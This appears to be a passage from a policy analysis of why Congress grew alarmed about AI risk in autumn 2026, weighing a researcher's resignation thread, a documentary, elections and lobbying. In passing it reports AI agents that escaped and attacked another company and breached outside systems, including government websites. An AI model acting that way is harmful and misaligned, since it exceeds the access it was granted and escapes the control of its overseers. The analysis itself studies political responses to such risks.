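The claim that the post created the agenda therefore fails a hoop test for the first five proposals, which all existed before the post. Even the select committee, which sounds like a response to an emergency, was under discussion the previous week, when Lieu and Representative Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, about it. The proposed ban on superintelligence may also predate the post, since paddo says Sanders was already drafting a bill for a pause.

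The two inquiries passed the test on dates, but they were about the July attack. The attack explains well why the senators wrote, though less well why they did so seven weeks after OpenAI's admission and the day after Coxon's thread. Congress spends most of August away from Washington, which could account for part of the delay. The thread probably affected the timing of the inquiries more than their subject.

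Luna's call for a special session is the clearest example of a new proposal. It was also one of the least practical, because members seeking re-election were about to go home to campaign.

### What moved the lawmakers?

Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in the Wall Street Journal, thought politicians were alarmed because most had never heard from a researcher before. This may be true of most members, but not of those who had worked on AI longest. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. He gave much the same warning as Coxon, but nothing like the alarm of 2026 followed.

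The comparison suggests that an insider's expertise was not enough to alarm Congress, though it is an imperfect test because no AI agent had escaped and attacked another company in 2024. The incidents of July 2026 weren't immediately enough either. They led to a few bills but no rush of statements from dozens of members, and neither did a letter from employees of AI companies that month. Most likely, the incidents and the thread alarmed Congress in combination, because the incidents made the warning believable and the thread made it difficult to ignore.

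Lawmakers' own statements fit this, though they are brief. Cruz, who had read the whole thread, called the subject "scary stuff", and Lieu treated the post as further evidence for an existing bill. Neither said he had changed his mind about what the law should be. Cruz's remark is good evidence that the thread got his attention, and he made it within a day, so he had little time to embellish the memory.

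A Democrat who leads the party's members on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The same person supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn about the subject. Support for the committee therefore does not show that someone believed in the danger.

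### Testimony or popular media?

The reactions to Coxon's thread make more sense if we think of it as expert testimony that reached officials through a popular channel.

Opponents attacked Coxon's independence, as they might a witness's. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, shared posts asking whether he was coordinating with non-profits that warn about AI and give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. People would have little reason to ask this about a novelist, because a speaker's independence matters only when people are relying on what the speaker knows.

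Coxon's credibility as a witness was mixed. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, mostly training models, and had moved to safety research a week before he left. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. But he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of exaggerating for money, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Hubinger's support probably mattered more to a careful listener, because he studied the problem full-time and still worked at Anthropic.

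If the thread counts as popular media, the episode seems to show that anything with enough views can alarm a legislature, and a film-maker could hope to do the same. If it counts as testimony, film-makers have much less reason for hope, because a studio can pay to reach a large audience but can't make the head of alignment science at a leading company confirm the plot. In that case, the alarm should also last as long as insiders keep agreeing, whereas attention to a post that was only popular should fade within days, as the discussion did in King, Schneer and White's experiments.

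The alarm lasted, but this is weak evidence of the thread's effect, because later events gave legislators plenty of reasons to worry about AI that had nothing to do with X. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in the same week as the thread. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Later in the month companies disclosed that agents had breached more outside systems, including government websites.

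### Elections and lobbying

Most of the members who called for action were Democrats, and many talked about what they would do if they won. Representative Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority in the next Congress and said Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing. With eight weeks until the election, Democrats could use the issue to accuse Johnson of ignoring a danger that even the industry admitted.

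The election may well explain why so many members joined in and why the two parties' leaders reacted so differently. But it can't explain the whole response, since Luna, Cruz and Hawley are Republicans. It also can't explain why the response began on 9 September instead of a week earlier.

Lobbyists were active on every side. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company meant to use it. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI agenda, dismissed the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". Industry groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on the elections. Such spending can shape a bill over months, but it does little to explain a burst of statements in one day, especially since most of the money came from companies that wanted light rules.

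On this evidence, the thread and the coverage of it probably explain most of why the alarm arose when it did and a good part of why it spread so widely, but they explain very little of what members proposed.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is more likely than most films to have contributed to the alarm. The documentary is about whether AI will destroy humanity, and it came to Netflix in the middle of the alarm. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and Charlie Tyrell directed it.

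Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will inherit. Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) counts more than 30 interviews, including ones with Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. When Roher speaks of humanity's "collapse", Eliezer Yudkowsky corrects him, because Yudkowsky expects an abrupt extermination. Tristan Harris, the campaigner who met Biden in 2023, says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. A second group of experts promises cures and abundance, and Roher ends up somewhere between the two groups.

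Reviewers disagreed about the film's overall effect. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the optimists sounded naive and the doomsayers more realistic. The UPI critic in Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* thought the film allayed the most extreme fears. LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες* summarises a *New York Times* review that found it more confusing than clarifying. If critics drew such different lessons, ordinary viewers probably did too.

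Like the September alarm, the film began with warnings from insiders. Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that people inside AI companies had called him after ChatGPT came out and asked him to help wake up institutions. He and his colleagues took the idea of a film to the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. He wanted to reach people in places like Kentucky and Kansas, for whom the subject was too technical.

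The makers and participants also wanted political results. The film ends with five things viewers can do, and a campaign website invites them to demand a say in decisions about AI. The Center for Humane Technology, the non-profit that Harris co-founded, asks people in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) to share the film with five others, host screenings and create "massive public pressure". The campaign deliberately tries to influence policy indirectly, through the public. There is no sign of a screening for members of Congress, which would have been the direct route.

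The release dates don't support a large role for the film in the alarm. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026) says it was shown at the Sundance festival on 27 January, then released in American cinemas on 27 March, on the streaming service Peacock on 15 May and on Netflix on 15 September. Netflix's own page for the film, *The AI Doc* (2026), confirms that Netflix carries it but gives no release date. The Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founders appear in the film, announced the Netflix release on 15 September, which matches Antena 3's date. The film reached Netflix a week after Coxon's thread and four days after Solender described a Congress in panic.

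This timing was more likely a coincidence than a campaign that included Coxon, Netflix and a Republican senator. The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) reported that some people found it suspicious, and the conservative writer Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?*, linked the release to a kill-switch bill in the Senate. But according to Becker's headline, the film was three years in the making, so its makers can't have planned it around a resignation in September. Streaming services also usually arrange such releases well ahead.

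The earlier releases could still have prepared some viewers to take Coxon seriously. The Center for Humane Technology wrote that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film, but this is roughly the number with access to it and doesn't measure how many watched. Surveys like those on *The Day After* would be needed to find an effect on opinion. Solender's and the Wall Street Journal's accounts of what alarmed Congress don't mention the film.

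A second documentary shows more clearly how culture can follow events. Netflix's *Instadocs* (2026) announced a quickly made film about the Hugging Face attack, featuring interviews with Hugging Face's chief executive and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Its release date was 12 October, a month after Congress had become alarmed. In a few years, someone who remembers only that Netflix released two frightening documentaries about AI that autumn could easily think they caused the alarm.

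### From the accord to December

Trump at first called the warnings about AI safety a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with technology executives that asks for internal controls and outside auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

The White House was already in advanced talks with AI companies about voluntary standards on 1 July, before anyone had heard of the attack on Hugging Face, so the accord can't simply be credited to the alarm. Trump preferred voluntary rules from the start, though Amodei's essay and the public argument that followed may have persuaded him to hold a signing ceremony with the executives.

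Leaders abroad were also discussing the danger. Altman warned the UN Security Council on 23 September that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The same month, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), which does not commit them to spend money or pass laws.

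In October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their security incidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. Unlike the accord, the subpoenas were compulsory, but the commission issued them under its ordinary powers.

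Democrats then won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but Congress still hadn't agreed on what to do about AI. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the proposed select committee because it would take work away from their committees. Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to allow stricter state laws and to cover AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not signed on by the end of November. In September he had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. AP reported in early December that members still disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws.

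Even an agreed bill would face obstacles in 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that Trump can veto it, that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Democrats are divided between safety standards, licences and liability. It predicts that hearings and requests for documents will come first. Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the request is not legally binding.

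### Did Congress accept the warning?

Coxon's thread has nearly every element of a securitising move, as securitisation theory defines it. It presents humanity as the thing to protect, the end of the decade as the deadline, and a temporary ban on more capable models as the exceptional response. Congress was the audience that could authorise such a ban.

The move failed with that audience, although some members accepted it. Sanders and Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and in December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. But neither chamber voted for exceptional measures, and the leading proposals were for standards, audits and incident reports, which are ordinary tools of regulation. In the Copenhagen School's terms, Congress moved AI risk further into normal politics, where members argue about committees and state powers.

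The looser 1998 version of the theory is harder to rule out. In the Politico poll, more Americans wanted a pause in AI development than wanted it to continue, which suggests that a government might have been able to justify a pause. But the Republicans who controlled the floor until January showed no sign of thinking they could justify one to their own voters, and most Democrats did not ask for one.

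The government had already forced two powerful models off the market in June, three months before Coxon's thread. It acted after private briefings and used a tool meant for national security.

Another story that autumn moved Congress faster. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a Chinese agent. Bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China already existed. Lau and colleagues recount that within about a month, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This news story also dealt with AI, but the threat was a rival country, a remedy had already been drafted, and the leaders of both parties could support it without slowing down American companies.

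Harris said in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each side's fear of losing to the other. In December 2026 the leaders of Congress were still more afraid of losing to China.
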